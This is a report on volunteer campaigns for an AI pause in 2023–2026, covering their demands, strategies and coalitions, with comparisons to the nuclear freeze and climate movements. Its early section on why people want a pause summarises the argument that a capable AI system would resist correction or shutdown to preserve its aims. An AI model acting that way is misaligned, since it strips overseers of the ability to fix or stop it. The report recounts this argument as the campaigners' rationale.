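# What makes volunteer movements on AI risk effective and durable

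## The groups, what they ask for and what counts as success

Volunteer movements on AI risk are sustained public campaigns in which mostly unpaid people try to turn worry about advanced AI into political pressure. Many want a pause in the development of more powerful general-purpose AI, usually one that binds every country and that inspectors can verify. Others ask for binding safeguards, or for a public say in how companies and governments use the technology. Nearly all the groups formed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most are small. They march, write to legislators, give talks and occasionally lock the doors of a company's office.

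### Why some people want a pause

The leading AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most mental work, and some intend to go well beyond that. ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers, defines superintelligent AI on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. The group thinks such AI could arrive before 2030 and that nobody has a method for containing it.

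The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe starts with how developers build it. They train a modern AI system rather than write its behavior line by line, and they cannot yet reliably check what aims the training has produced. People can repair a wrong aim as long as they can correct the system or switch it off. But a system able to out-plan its overseers would have a reason to prevent the repair, since being switched off gets in the way of almost any aim. AI that does AI research could also shorten the time it takes to go from roughly human ability to far greater ability, leaving little time to notice mistakes. Futurism reported in March 2026 that Michaël Trazzi, who organizes the San Francisco group Stop the AI Race, gave self-improving AI as his reason for protesting.

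Some people inside the companies agree. *National Walkout to Freeze AI · October 20*, a page by the new American campaign Irreplaceable, quotes Evan Hubinger, who runs stress tests of AI systems at Anthropic. In the quote, he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. This is one expert's judgment, and other researchers think the danger is remote.

The usual argument for a pause, rather than just better safety rules, is that many company leaders and politicians keep going because they believe someone more reckless would carry on if they stopped. A halt by one company or country would not change that, so da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, ask for a treaty that binds everyone. They call the pause a means and would switch to a better one if they found it. They also list the objections they meet most: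 that a pause is unachievable, that public opinion has little influence on such a decision, and that a mass movement will drift into general hostility to AI. A related demand leaves most AI alone and prohibits only superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call for such a prohibition, to last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely.

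### From Utrecht to Downing Street, 2023–2026

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first action, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was a protest by a handful of people outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Volunteers, most of whom had never organized anything, joined through an online chat server and weekly calls, and some started groups in their own countries by handing out flyers or contacting politicians. PauseAI timed its larger protests to coincide with the government summits on AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 (with protests in thirteen countries) and in France in February 2025. In June 2025 it protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments, and ran its first training conference for volunteers.

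Not all of the groups began with a concern about extinction. Encode Justice, now usually called Encode, began in July 2020, when Sneha Revanur, then 15, campaigned against a California ballot measure that would have expanded the use of algorithms in the justice system. The measure lost by 13 points. Her student network stayed together and later added catastrophic risk to its concerns. Stop AI took up civil disobedience against OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes Wynd Kaufmyn, who was jailed in August 2026 for locking the company's doors, as the first person to go to jail for an anti-AI protest.

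Professional organizers arrived in 2026. PauseAI changed its leadership in December 2025, and over the following months a paid team under Maxime Fournes replaced a loose group of about twenty people. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in the United States in January and handed it to Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, in August. That same month, climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched Irreplaceable.

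A trigger event followed, meaning a sudden event that brings wide attention to an issue and many new people to a movement. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and Hubinger gave his estimate the same day. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that campaigners were outside Downing Street within days. In San Francisco, where much of the industry works, Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, called a march at two days' notice to demand that the city declare an AI emergency. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people, a small crowd given how big the news was.

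The autumn was busier. On October 20, Irreplaceable held a walkout across 50 US cities and campuses to demand a freeze on AI development, which KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered from outside OpenAI's headquarters. On November 21, PauseAI UK marched through London. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts the crowd at around 1,000, while Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reports that hundreds walked from the BBC to Downing Street. On December 5, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug organized a march of hundreds along the same route, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, to call for state controls on AI and on the growth of data centers. Pull the Plug's *About Us* asks for citizens' assemblies rather than a pause. In these assemblies, ordinary people would hear from experts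 and make decisions that the government would have to carry out.

### The main groups in December 2026

| Group | Began | Demand | Main methods | Who does the work | Latest sign of size or activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | May 2023 | Pause under a binding treaty | Protests, emails to legislators, training | Paid core team; mostly volunteer chapters | Over 15 national groups; about 200 volunteer applications a month (mid-2026) |
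| PauseAI US | Active by 2024 | Pause under a global treaty | Lobbying, letter-writing workshops, protests | Staff, with volunteer actions | No dependable count |
| PauseAI UK | Active by 2025 | Pause until safety and democratic controls exist | Marches, open letters | Mostly volunteers | Up to 1,000 marchers, November 21 |
| Stop AI | 2024 | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Blockades and other civil disobedience | Volunteers | Activist jailed in August; no dependable count |
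| Stop The AI Race | Active by September 2025 | Every lab's chief executive to promise a pause if all the others pause | Marches on company offices | Small core around Trazzi; volunteer marchers | Nearly 200 marchers in March; joined the October walkout |
| Humans in Control | January 2026 | Verifiable agreement not to build AI that people cannot control | Talks, local teams, questions to candidates | Staff who coach volunteer leaders | Teams in several states; day of action called for November 14 |
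| Irreplaceable | August 2026 | Freeze now; federal law by 2030 | Walkouts, petitions, coalition-building | Staff, with volunteer actions | 50 cities and campuses, October 20 |
| Pull The Plug | Active by 2026 | Binding citizens' assemblies | Marches, local groups, university campaign | Team of five; volunteer local groups | Hundreds on the joint march, December 5 |
| ControlAI | Briefing lawmakers since November 2024 | Prohibition of superintelligence | Briefings, media, tools for contacting representatives | Staff, with volunteer actions | Over 400 lawmakers briefed; over 125 UK lawmakers in support |
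| Encode Justice | July 2020 | Safeguards, from surveillance to catastrophic risk | Student organizing, policy advocacy | Staff, with student volunteers | No dependable count |

Paid people do the central work at ControlAI and Encode, so neither is a volunteer movement in the strict sense. This section includes them because they draw on the same supporters and offer volunteers a different way to spend their time.

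The last column mixes measures that cannot be added together. Someone who applies to volunteer may never do so, and someone who marches may never come back. PauseAI had no participation numbers until it began using an email tool called Activoice in early 2026. How much a group's numbers matter also depends on whether it is mobilizing or organizing. Mobilizing gets people who already care to take a specific, usually easy, action, such as sending an email or joining a march. Organizing builds relationships and skills so that volunteers take on more responsibility over time. Humans in Control organizes through what it calls a snowflake model, in which staff coach volunteer leaders, who then recruit and coach teams of their own. Twenty people running such teams could matter more than a few hundred marchers.

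### What "effective" and "durable" mean

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson separated two kinds of success. A group gains acceptance when the people it is challenging come to treat it as a legitimate voice for some set of interests, for example by consulting it or negotiating with it. It gains new advantages when the people it speaks for get something it was fighting for. Gamson used the term co-optation for acceptance without new advantages, and preemption for new advantages without acceptance.

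By these measures, the AI groups have won some acceptance. ControlAI has briefed the UK prime minister's office. Eight members of the European Parliament attended a conference PauseAI held there in February 2026, and one of them, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. This frustrating kind of acceptance explains why da Rui and Fournes want to build a constituency of voters whom politicians can see and count, and who will remember how those politicians acted. As for new advantages, no government has agreed to a pause. The groups also define success differently. Humans in Control wants the winner of the 2028 presidential election to take meaningful executive action in early 2029, with an international agreement to follow. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims for binding federal rules to be enacted by January 1, 2030.

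A new law would not by itself show that a movement had succeeded, because the law could miss its purpose. One commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* relays a scenario in which AI companies form a sham self-regulation body, get it a seat on the panel that decides which research may go ahead, and then block everyone's work but their own. The commenter supports campaigning for a stop and doesn't think the scenario is likely enough to abandon the campaign. But a movement could win regulation this way without reducing the danger, so the new advantages worth counting are rules that restrain the most powerful systems, and someone has to check the details of the rules to see whether they do.

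"Durable" also needs two meanings. For volunteers it means staying, usually measured by the retention rate, the share of active volunteers who are still active after a set period. For an organization it means surviving the events that tend to close small groups, such as the founder leaving, money running out or a year of reduced news coverage. Humans in Control has already survived a change of director, but it says it is too early to know whether its volunteers will stay and run teams without close staff direction.

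These aims can conflict. Tighter control over an organization's messages and the use of its name can protect it from drift or capture, but it takes decisions away from people who joined to help make them. Volunteers may stay longer if they can work on whatever angers them about AI, but the group's purpose then slowly changes. PauseAI currently faces this problem. A founding director of its Australian branch, commenting on da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances.

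Urgency can also strain volunteers. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who has put her astrophysics studies on hold because she believes AI could end humanity within two years, and who cries about it a few times a week. An organization gains a great deal from such a person this year, but she bears the strain. Being open about money can be awkward too. PauseAI announced in mid-2026 that its central money would run out in October, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the same post appeared, a reader asked what chapter organizers had been told and what would happen to their projects. PauseAI UK held a march in November, so at least one chapter kept going past that month, but we can't tell from this how the central team is doing.

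### Why compare AI with climate, nuclear weapons and the internet

These groups are all too new to show what lasts, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Climate campaigns are an obvious source because, as with AI, the worst harm lies in the future, no country can prevent it alone, and a rich industry resists limits. The AI groups also inherit directly from climate campaigns, through Warnow, Irreplaceable's founders and Extinction Rebellion.

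The anti-nuclear movement is a closer match for the demand itself. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) makes its case through the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s. Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst, proposed in a four-page manifesto that the United States and the Soviet Union together stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was simple and mutual, and it won 59% of the vote in three Massachusetts districts that Ronald Reagan carried in 1980. In June 1982 an estimated 1 million people marched to Central Park in New York. Irreplaceable cites that march as a precedent and adds that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". They did so after the march, but neither government adopted the freeze as Forsberg wrote it, and historians disagree about how much the movement changed Reagan's course.

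Digital-rights campaigns also show how quickly people can mobilize against a technical policy that few had heard of. In January 2012 thousands of websites went dark in protest at the Stop Online Piracy Act, and the US Congress shelved the bill within days. That July the European Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement after street protests across Europe. But both campaigns blocked a proposed measure, while an AI pause needs governments to write a new rule and enforce it for years, which is a much longer job for volunteers.

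AI also differs from all of these cases in that campaigners may have very little time, which matters for strategy. Climate groups have had decades to train leaders and recover from defeats, whereas a campaigner who expects superintelligence before 2030 may have one election cycle. Slow organizing could take too long to have an effect on that timeline, but her group will have to explain the failed forecast to its volunteers if superintelligence hasn't arrived by then.

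The AI catastrophe these groups warn about has no victims yet, so there is no equivalent of a flooded town or poisoned river where a campaign could begin. People are already losing jobs to AI and living beside its data centers, which is one reason marches about AI attract such mixed crowds. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests about future superintelligence, with hedged demands such as a pause by every company if all the others pause, can rally only a limited number of people for now.

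The small number of companies at the frontier both helps and hinders these groups. Campaigners can direct their demands at a few chief executives, and mutual promises are at least imaginable when so few people have to make them. Stop the AI Race points out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. But a few rich companies can also coordinate their lobbying more easily than a scattered public can organize a response.

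Another difficulty is that many people like using AI. Lovely notes that the public took up ChatGPT faster than any earlier consumer software. Climate campaigners face a similar problem with cars and cheap flights, unlike campaigners against nuclear weapons, which the public never used. Several AI groups respond by insisting that they are not against the technology. Pull the Plug rejects the label "anti-AI", and Humans in Control expects AI to bring substantial benefits. A pause as most of them define it would leave today's chatbots running and stop companies from building more powerful ones, which takes longer to explain than "ban the bomb".

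## Choosing a demand, a route to policy and allies

A volunteer group has to decide early what it wants, how its work could bring that about and whom it will work with. These decisions constrain one another. For example, a demand precise enough for a treaty may mean little to a nurses' union, and the members of a coalition large enough to hold a mass protest may not agree on what to ask the government for.

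### PauseAI's theory of influence

PauseAI has explained its reasoning in more detail than most groups. Da Rui and Fournes begin their explanation with an imaginary meeting in Brussels, where an expert from ControlAI briefs a member of the European Parliament. The member leaves more or less convinced that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but does nothing. She would have to oppose companies whose money her government wants, before her colleagues were ready to do the same, and her constituents write to her about other issues.

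Now suppose that for six months she has been hearing from voters who care about AI and will remember at the next election how she acted. The expert's briefing is the same as before, but it is now easier for her to agree with it, act on it and defend her decision to her colleagues.

The story is based on a real case, in which Saskia Bricmont asked for more public support. Her request is weak evidence, since a politician with no intention of acting could say the same thing without risk. Still, the mechanism is plausible. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians to fund managers. A manager who loses money keeps his clients if everybody else lost money that year, but goes broke if he is the only one. A politician who warns about AI before her colleagues do risks being wrong alone, and she is less isolated if many voters visibly agree with her.

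Da Rui and Fournes think an international pause needs five things:

- a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain by signing;
- agreement among experts and other elites that pausing is the responsible course;
- enough political will in several major powers that staying out becomes unattractive;
- a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
- the capacity to turn a trigger event into political action.

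They say PauseAI can supply the public mandate, the political will and the ability to respond to events. They leave treaty design and agreement among elites mostly to researchers and policy organizations.

The claim about major powers is the hardest to believe. In mid-2026 PauseAI had no organized presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leadership, so PauseAI was building pressure mainly in Europe and Australia. It hopes that a country such as Britain could convene the talks, as Britain did for the Bletchley Park summit, and that chapters in many countries would weaken the belief that the other side will never stop. Da Rui and Fournes also concede that governments agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency pushing for them. They think AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain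 from continuing to develop it.

PauseAI UK has sketched two ways volunteers might get a government to act. It could become a special-interest lobby, like the one for American sugar growers, with 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 20 in each member of parliament's constituency. Or it could become a mass movement that brings a million people to Westminster after a serious AI accident and forces the prime minister to open negotiations. It is pursuing both for now. But a lobby can be small and single-minded if it is relentless, while a march of a million has to include people who agree on very little beyond its demand.

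### Moyer's four roles

PauseAI expects to share the work with others, and it takes its division of labor from Bill Moyer, an American organizer who worked in the civil rights movement and against nuclear power. In *Doing Democracy* (2001), Moyer argued that a lasting movement needs people in four roles at once. Citizens show that ordinary, respectable people share the concern. Rebels force the issue onto the public agenda through protest and defiance. Change agents educate people, organize local groups and build coalitions until a majority is on their side. Reformers work inside institutions, briefing officials and drafting laws. Moyer thought a movement tends to stall when nobody fills one of these roles, or when one crowds out the rest.

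Da Rui and Fournes put ControlAI among the reformers, and count science communicators and worried researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton as citizens. They call PauseAI a change agent even though it marches, because it uses marches to show how many voters care. They reserve "rebel" for groups that build on general anger at AI, and keep some distance from those groups. This is a slightly odd use of Moyer's term, since his effective rebels broke rules nonviolently for a clear purpose. Stop AI fits that description better than groups built on general anger do.

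Moyer also thought people could play each role badly. A rebel can put off the public he needs, and a reformer can settle for a deal that the movement would never accept. Moyer drew this from years of campaigning rather than systematic research, and da Rui and Fournes treat it as a rule of thumb. It is most useful for spotting gaps, because people starting an AI group can ask which of these roles nobody near them is filling instead of copying whichever group gets the most press.

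### What skeptics doubt

Many people who worry about AI doubt that a mass movement is worth the effort. Some think public opinion will have little influence because a few governments and companies will decide on security and commercial grounds. PauseAI replies that organized voters change what politicians can do without risking their seats, even politicians who already agree. This is probably true of legislators, but they may not be the ones who decide. In *How to Save the World*, a paper on citizen campaigns about nuclear weapons, the sociologist David Meyer points out that very few officials control nuclear policy directly and that even members of Congress have mostly indirect influence. Presidents and their negotiators would also largely control an AI treaty.

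One skeptical reader of PauseAI UK's plans estimated a 0.5% chance that its million-person march would lead to government action. The reader multiplied a 50% chance that protests keep doubling in size, a 10% chance of an accident serious enough to alarm the public, and a 10% chance that the government then responds. PauseAI UK objected that a government is much more likely to respond after an accident, and put the chance of such an accident at about 30%. If the government then had a 50% chance of responding, the total would be 7.5%. These are all guesses, but even the optimistic estimate depends heavily on an accident that campaigners can't control and wouldn't want.

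Others fear that a mass movement will become hostile to technology in general or tied to one political party. PauseAI accepts that this could happen and tries to prevent it with rules that bind its chapters, language that people across the political spectrum can accept, and the demand itself. PauseAI UK thinks that having the demand in its name is a good safeguard, since its leaders will often be tempted to weaken the message for short-term gain. These safeguards have not yet been tested in a large movement.

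Da Rui and Fournes tell people who think a pause is unattainable that an organized constituency would help any serious safety law, and that the belief that nobody can stop the race is itself a reason why nobody tries. The first argument is stronger because it applies even if one expects the treaty to fail. The second is weaker because pessimism could stop people in London from trying and still be accurate about Beijing. Their evidence on China is mixed. China's 2025 AI safety framework lists loss of control among the risks it tracks, and leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about extinction, but Beijing is also reportedly planning to spend $295 billion on data centers.

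### The Nuclear Freeze campaign

The best historical test of a simple, mutual demand is the American campaign for a nuclear freeze. Before it began, several large peace groups were asking the United States alone to stop building nuclear weapons. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg told activists at a meeting to ask this of both superpowers instead. She promised that if they did, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you," the historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. She and three peace organizations published her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in April 1980.

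Asking both sides to stop helped the campaign a great deal politically, because opponents could no longer dismiss the idea as one-sided disarmament. The two arsenals were roughly equal, so a halt would not leave either country behind. Ordinary people could also understand the idea without learning the names of missiles. In *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, a review of Henry Maar's history of the campaign, Cortright (2022) agrees with Maar that the idea was both conservative and radical. It didn't ask either side to give up a weapon unilaterally, but it would have stopped the whole system of testing and production.

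Forsberg and a colleague planned a campaign of about four years that would win over peace groups, then major interest groups, then middle America, and only then bring the freeze into elections. Activists in western Massachusetts didn't wait, and Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, helped collect over 12,000 signatures to put the freeze on the November 1980 ballot in three state senate districts. Wittner writes that the early vote dismayed the movement's leaders, but the freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, an earlier paper on the White House's response, that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities Reagan won.

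That result gave people elsewhere something to copy. They took the freeze to town meetings, city councils, churches and professional associations, often through groups they already belonged to. The national campaign turned down offers from East Coast peace groups and put its headquarters in St. Louis because it wanted to be associated with Middle America. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. The Central Park rally followed that June, though one estimate puts the crowd at 750,000 rather than a million. In the fall, the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and passed in all but Arizona. According to an article from the University of Notre Dame, more than 18 million votes were cast on the freeze that year, 60% of them in favor.

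The campaign's results in Congress were less satisfying. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a freeze resolution. Forsberg had not meant her proposal as a bill, and the campaign had wanted several more years of local work before going to Washington, but it could hardly refuse such sponsors. Members then added qualifying amendments until the text was muddled and contradictory. The House passed it in May 1983. The resolution was nonbinding and, according to Cortright, did nothing to restrain the nuclear buildup. The Republican-majority Senate rejected a similar resolution.

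Meanwhile the Reagan administration attacked the campaign and borrowed from it. Reagan claimed in November 1982 that foreign agents had helped to start it, though the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. But in a White House memo that Maar found, James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, argued that the administration would have to adopt "freeze language" to win over part of the movement. In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles, which offered frightened voters a different way to feel safe. In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform. Reagan campaigned as a man of peace and won 49 states.

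News coverage fell away after 1983, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older peace organization. Maar thinks the campaign's own success hurt it, because politicians used its popularity to win elections while diluting its proposal, and the missile-defense plan took its momentum. Meyer argues more generally that people stop mobilizing when institutions seem able to manage a problem, whether or not they have solved it. Cortright thinks the collapse has been overstated. Membership of allied groups kept rising after 1984, and a parallel campaign helped cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50.

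### What the Freeze changed

The freeze itself never became policy, so any influence the campaign had must lie in other outcomes. Wittner gives the campaign the most credit, arguing that it achieved its objectives because Washington and Moscow had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s. But the Soviet Union was falling apart by then, and the campaign had peaked almost ten years earlier. Wittner acknowledges that Mikhail Gorbachev had a great deal to do with what happened in between, but adds that Gorbachev often met Western peace activists and adopted some of their ideas.

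The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2018) makes a more modest and more convincing claim in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*. He finds that the campaign made the Reagan administration start talks with the Soviets earlier than it had intended and speed up work on its own proposals. Protesters had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began, but they could later help a president get a treaty through the Senate. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) combined case studies with a statistical analysis of the Cold War and found that protest contributed significantly to American decisions to seek arms talks.

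Meyer also thinks that getting Reagan to call nuclear war unwinnable was a small gain that led to larger ones, since the return to arms control later gave Gorbachev room for reform. Some of Reagan's biographers say he had always hated nuclear weapons and needed no pushing, but the timing and the testimony of his own officials count against them. Reagan first said that "a nuclear war cannot be won" in April 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution. His national security adviser Robert McFarlane told Wittner that the White House saw the campaign as a possible threat in the 1984 election. In the fall of 1983, according to his secretary of state, Reagan said that if arms control remained an issue he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The movement may have brought out a feeling he already had, which Knopf also considers possible.

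A government can adopt a demand in bad faith and end up bound by it. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviets removed theirs. That evening, according to the History News Network, the State Department's Richard Burt told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from protesters' banners. The administration meant the offer to blunt the protests, and many observers assumed Moscow would refuse. Six years later the two countries signed a treaty that eliminated both sets of missiles.

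This history supports PauseAI's claim that public pressure can make it harder for leaders to do nothing, but it gives much less support to the idea that a movement can dictate the terms of a treaty. A partial success can also weaken a campaign before it gets what it asked for. According to the Foreign Policy Association's *Reflections 30th anniversary June 12 peace rally*, Reagan weakened the movement by embracing disarmament, and people lost sight of the narrower aim of stopping production. Something similar happened after governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963. Meyer says the number of tests then rose because the superpowers continued them underground, where they bothered fewer people.

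AI campaigners faced a similar situation in September 2026, when the heads of leading companies began to call for slower development. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, responded within days with *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Irreplaceable quoted the executives on its walkout page as a reason to join. Neither group took the executives' concern as a sign that somebody was now dealing with the problem.

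A pause also lacks one of the freeze's advantages, which was that the superpowers had roughly equal arsenals in 1980. A country that is behind in AI when a pause begins would stay behind, so its government will want something in return. PauseAI UK's proposal is sensible but too complicated for a slogan. It would give any sufficiently large group of countries a veto over the release of superhuman AI, so that those who fear missing out could bargain for a share of the benefits.

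### Narrow and broad demands

PauseAI and Stop the AI Race make narrow demands. PauseAI UK argues that focusing on future AI lets it grow as the technology improves, because people who become alarmed look for a group that shares their concern. Trazzi is more selective about his audience. He told the newsletter Understanding AI, for *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, that he hadn't tried to hold the largest possible anti-AI protest in March 2026. He wanted a demand that company leaders and employees could support, especially people who had joined Anthropic because they expected it to be careful. The promise he wants from companies, to pause if everyone else does, doesn't specify what a pause would involve, which makes it easier for people who disagree about the details to march together. But those details will matter if a company ever accepts, and its lawyers will be ready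 to propose their own.

Irreplaceable asks for "a say, a stake, a slowdown", meaning public control over how companies use AI, an economy that works for everyone, and an end to the development of systems that could threaten humanity's existence. It plans to start from anger about layoffs, electricity bills, data centers and children's safety, bring unions, parents, nurses and faith leaders into a coalition in 2027, and then agree on a shared federal agenda. Pull the Plug's demand for binding citizens' assemblies is also broad, because it specifies only who should decide the policy, so people with opposite fears can support it. The risk for someone who wants a pause is that an assembly may not choose one.

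The case for breadth is that far more people already have a grievance against AI than are seriously worried about superintelligence. In September 2025 hundreds of people came to a planning meeting about a data center in Howell Township, Michigan, a town of about 8,000 where these meetings usually draw three people. The developer later withdrew. Understanding AI cites a count of more than 25 American data center projects that companies canceled in 2025 after local opposition, and no group asking for a pause has a comparable record.

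Turning those victories into pressure for a pause is harder. A developer who gives up in one town can try another, as one did in North Carolina. Neighbors who win may stop campaigning. Unions have won limits on AI in their contracts. But the labor journalist Brian Merchant told the newsletter that he didn't think the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, could say clearly what AI policy labor wants. He added that Senator Bernie Sanders's talk of extinction had alienated some people on the labor left, who suspect that companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving. Campaigners for a pause, by contrast, usually believe that AI is dangerous because it is improving so fast.

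Allying with data center opponents also raises a problem of honesty. Water use is the most common complaint against data centers, but Understanding AI reports that some AI safety advocates consider the complaint greatly exaggerated, and the newsletter agrees. KQED reported signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers" among protesters demanding a pause at the October walkout in San Francisco. A group that depends on people trusting its warnings about superintelligence has to decide whether it can ally with people who make a claim it thinks is wrong.

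### Two coalitions

Allies disagreed about the march that PauseAI and Pull the Plug held in London on February 28, 2026. PauseAI UK called it a great success in bringing together people who worry about present harms and people who worry about future ones, groups with a history of mutual suspicion. Da Rui and Fournes say that at an assembly after the march, participants who had come about current harms arrived at the demand for a pause by themselves. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, was annoyed by the march. In an account that Understanding AI quotes, he called most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and said he didn't want to support the mood, which he described as a generic left-wing dislike of big technology companies.

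Both may be right about what they saw, but the organizers had good reason to remember agreement, and nobody seems to have surveyed the crowd. Hazelden's complaint is useful because he supported alliances. He thought groups with deep disagreements should work together where they agree, and felt that the other side hadn't done its part. An advance agreement on what speakers would cover might have prevented the problem, or at least let him know what to expect.

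PauseAI has also tried to appeal to a widespread grievance without changing its demand. Its 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with employment and moves on to catastrophe. The French chapter brought in six partner organizations and collected more than seventy testimonies. The campaign lets PauseAI choose the order of the argument, which it can't do when it shares a stage with other groups. But people who come for help with their jobs may feel that the subject has changed.

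The October "Freeze AI" coalition was much larger. Irreplaceable lists 18 partners, among them the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, the union National Nurses United, the consumer organization Public Citizen, Women's March and Food & Water Watch. Only a few, such as Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race, began as AI groups. The others already have members, staff and experience that a new group would need years to build. They also gave the coalition a route through the courts. On November 12 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company to stop them from developing advanced AI. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) names the plaintiffs as Irreplaceable's education fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a freeze on frontier models until safety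 guardrails and public accountability are in place, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026). A lawsuit can succeed without broad public support, but courts rarely order an entire industry to stop, and a loss could make the demand look weaker.

Most of the well-known partners in the October coalition are on the political left, and no prominent conservative or religious organization is among them. PauseAI and PauseAI US are also absent. The group hopes to win a federal law and keep it through changes of government, and such a narrow coalition could make both harder.

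### How an issue becomes partisan

American climate politics shows how an issue can come to divide the parties. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Ten years later Gallup found that a little under half of both Republicans and Democrats thought global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only around four in ten Republicans did.

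The proposed remedy did much to make climate change a partisan issue. Action on climate came to mean a treaty and a cap on emissions, which threatened coal and oil states and bothered people who distrust government. Fossil-fuel companies and conservative think tanks spent years casting doubt on the science. Al Gore, a Democrat who had just lost a presidential election, became the best-known advocate for action. Most people don't study climate science, so they followed politicians they already trusted.

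Even then the split wasn't complete. John McCain, the Republican candidate in 2008, supported a cap on emissions. But when the House passed a bill to create one in June 2009, only eight Republicans voted for it, and the Senate never took it up. The conservative group Americans for Prosperity collected pledges from politicians to oppose climate taxes. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his primary badly, partly because he favored a carbon tax, and his colleagues concluded that supporting one could lose them their seats too.

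In the 2014 paper *Solution Aversion*, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested whether people's belief in a problem depends on the solution proposed. In one experiment, more than half of the Republicans accepted a scientific statement about rising temperatures when it came with a free-market solution, but fewer than a quarter did when the solution was government regulation. A pause is about as strong a form of regulation as anyone has proposed for software, so AI campaigners should expect some people to reject the danger because they dislike the solution.

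The Nuclear Freeze also became a partisan cause, and more quickly. It began with voters in towns that Reagan carried and a resolution with a Republican sponsor. Within about two years, the freeze was in the Democratic platform and Reagan was running against the candidate who had endorsed it. Many people then saw his victory as a defeat for the movement.

American opinion on AI has not divided in this way so far. In an NBC survey reported by Understanding AI, 46% of Americans had a negative impression of AI and 26% a positive one. Understanding AI found potential allies from Sanders to Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida. The Republican senator Josh Hawley worked with a Democrat on a bill to track job losses, and child safety has supporters in both parties. In Howell Township, an organizer described a crowd of goths and grandmothers and said the fight wasn't political.

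There are early signs of partisan sorting, however. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the bill to halt data center construction in March 2026, and in September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, proposed a ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. At the March protest in San Francisco, Trazzi and others were pleased to have "Bernie on our side", but Republicans in the crowd may have been less pleased. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that Guardrails Action warned politicians in October that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules. Progressive groups made this threat, though it applied to politicians of both parties.

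Groups have tried several ways to win support from both left and right. PauseAI UK sticks to one issue and avoids the vocabulary of left and right. PauseAI talks about freedom and self-determination, and it chose speakers from four political families for its conference at the European Parliament. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, has the broadest backing of these efforts. Its supporters include the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, along with the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America, PauseAI and ControlAI. An organization risks little by signing a statement about keeping humans in charge, and it would be much harder to get the same signatories to support a particular bill. But campaigners can use the list of signatories to find conservatives to approach before a bill has a Democratic sponsor.

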